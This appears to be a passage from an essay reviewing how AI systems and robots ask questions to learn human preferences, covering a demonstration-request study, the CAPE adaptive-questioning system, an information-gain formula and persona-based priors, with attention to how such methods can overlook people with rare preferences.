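Merker and colleagues' robot identifies features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells people it is uncertain about them, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. It then assumes the person was attending to them. In a study with 12 people, Merker and colleagues compared this with asking for more demonstrations without explanation, and with first showing people what the robot had learned so far. They measured the change in how well the robot's preferred paths served the intended goals, as a fraction of the gap between the worst and best paths.

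| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |
| Showed what it had learned | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

The improvement is small, and it disappeared (−0.017) when the learner did not use information about what people were attending to. When Merker and colleagues applied the same assumption about attention to all three groups, the groups no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. Asking thus seems to have helped largely by giving the learner information about how to interpret the new demonstrations. The test was also easier than real use would be, because the robot always named the right feature and the researchers had told everyone what to care about.

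The method can avoid pointless questions in cluttered scenes by first having a language model judge which features "a typical human would consider necessary" and drop the others. But it might then never ask the question that would reveal that someone cares about something unusual.

Questions that draw on a population prior can work well on average. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that learns from other people's full profiles which preferences go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often also like worked examples. CAPE asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of her preferences from her answers. Responses based on these predictions, tested on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, matched users' preferences 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.5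 percent for a system trained by reinforcement learning. When two users answered a question differently, CAPE changed its next question in 39 to 62 percent of cases, while the other system did so in at most 28 percent.

These users were simulated, and Bose and colleagues left out any preference that fewer than three users held, so the test provides little evidence about people with rare preferences. CAPE also treats users' answers as accurate, so it can learn that someone has an unusual preference, but not that she has made an unusual error in stating it.

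The way such systems choose questions can work against rare people too. One of CAPE's rules is to pick the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user. If k is the user's type, the expected reduction is

$$H(k) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(k \mid \text{answer})\big]$$

where H measures uncertainty in bits. If 2 percent of people are like Dora and the rest are like Ella, H(k) is only 0.14 bits, so no question about that difference can yield more. A question about a preference that divides people evenly can yield a full bit. A learner with five questions would ask about common differences first and might never reach the one that matters to Dora.

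The prior that a learner uses to choose its questions may not cover atypical people. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) builds its prior from personas that a language model generates, so it needs no earlier answers from the people it will serve. This helps with a new population, but the prior covers atypical people only if the language model generates personas like them.

Dora's ordinary choices give the learner no reason to single her out, so it would have to ask everyone about delayed rewards. Suppose one question could reliably identify people like her. When the good costs 130, asking is worth 70 units to Dora and nothing to Ella, or 1.4 units per person on average. A helper that maximizes only the average benefit would ask if answering took less than 1.4 units' worth of a person's time and patience. A longer question could be justified if the answer also applied to the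 person's later decisions about delayed rewards.
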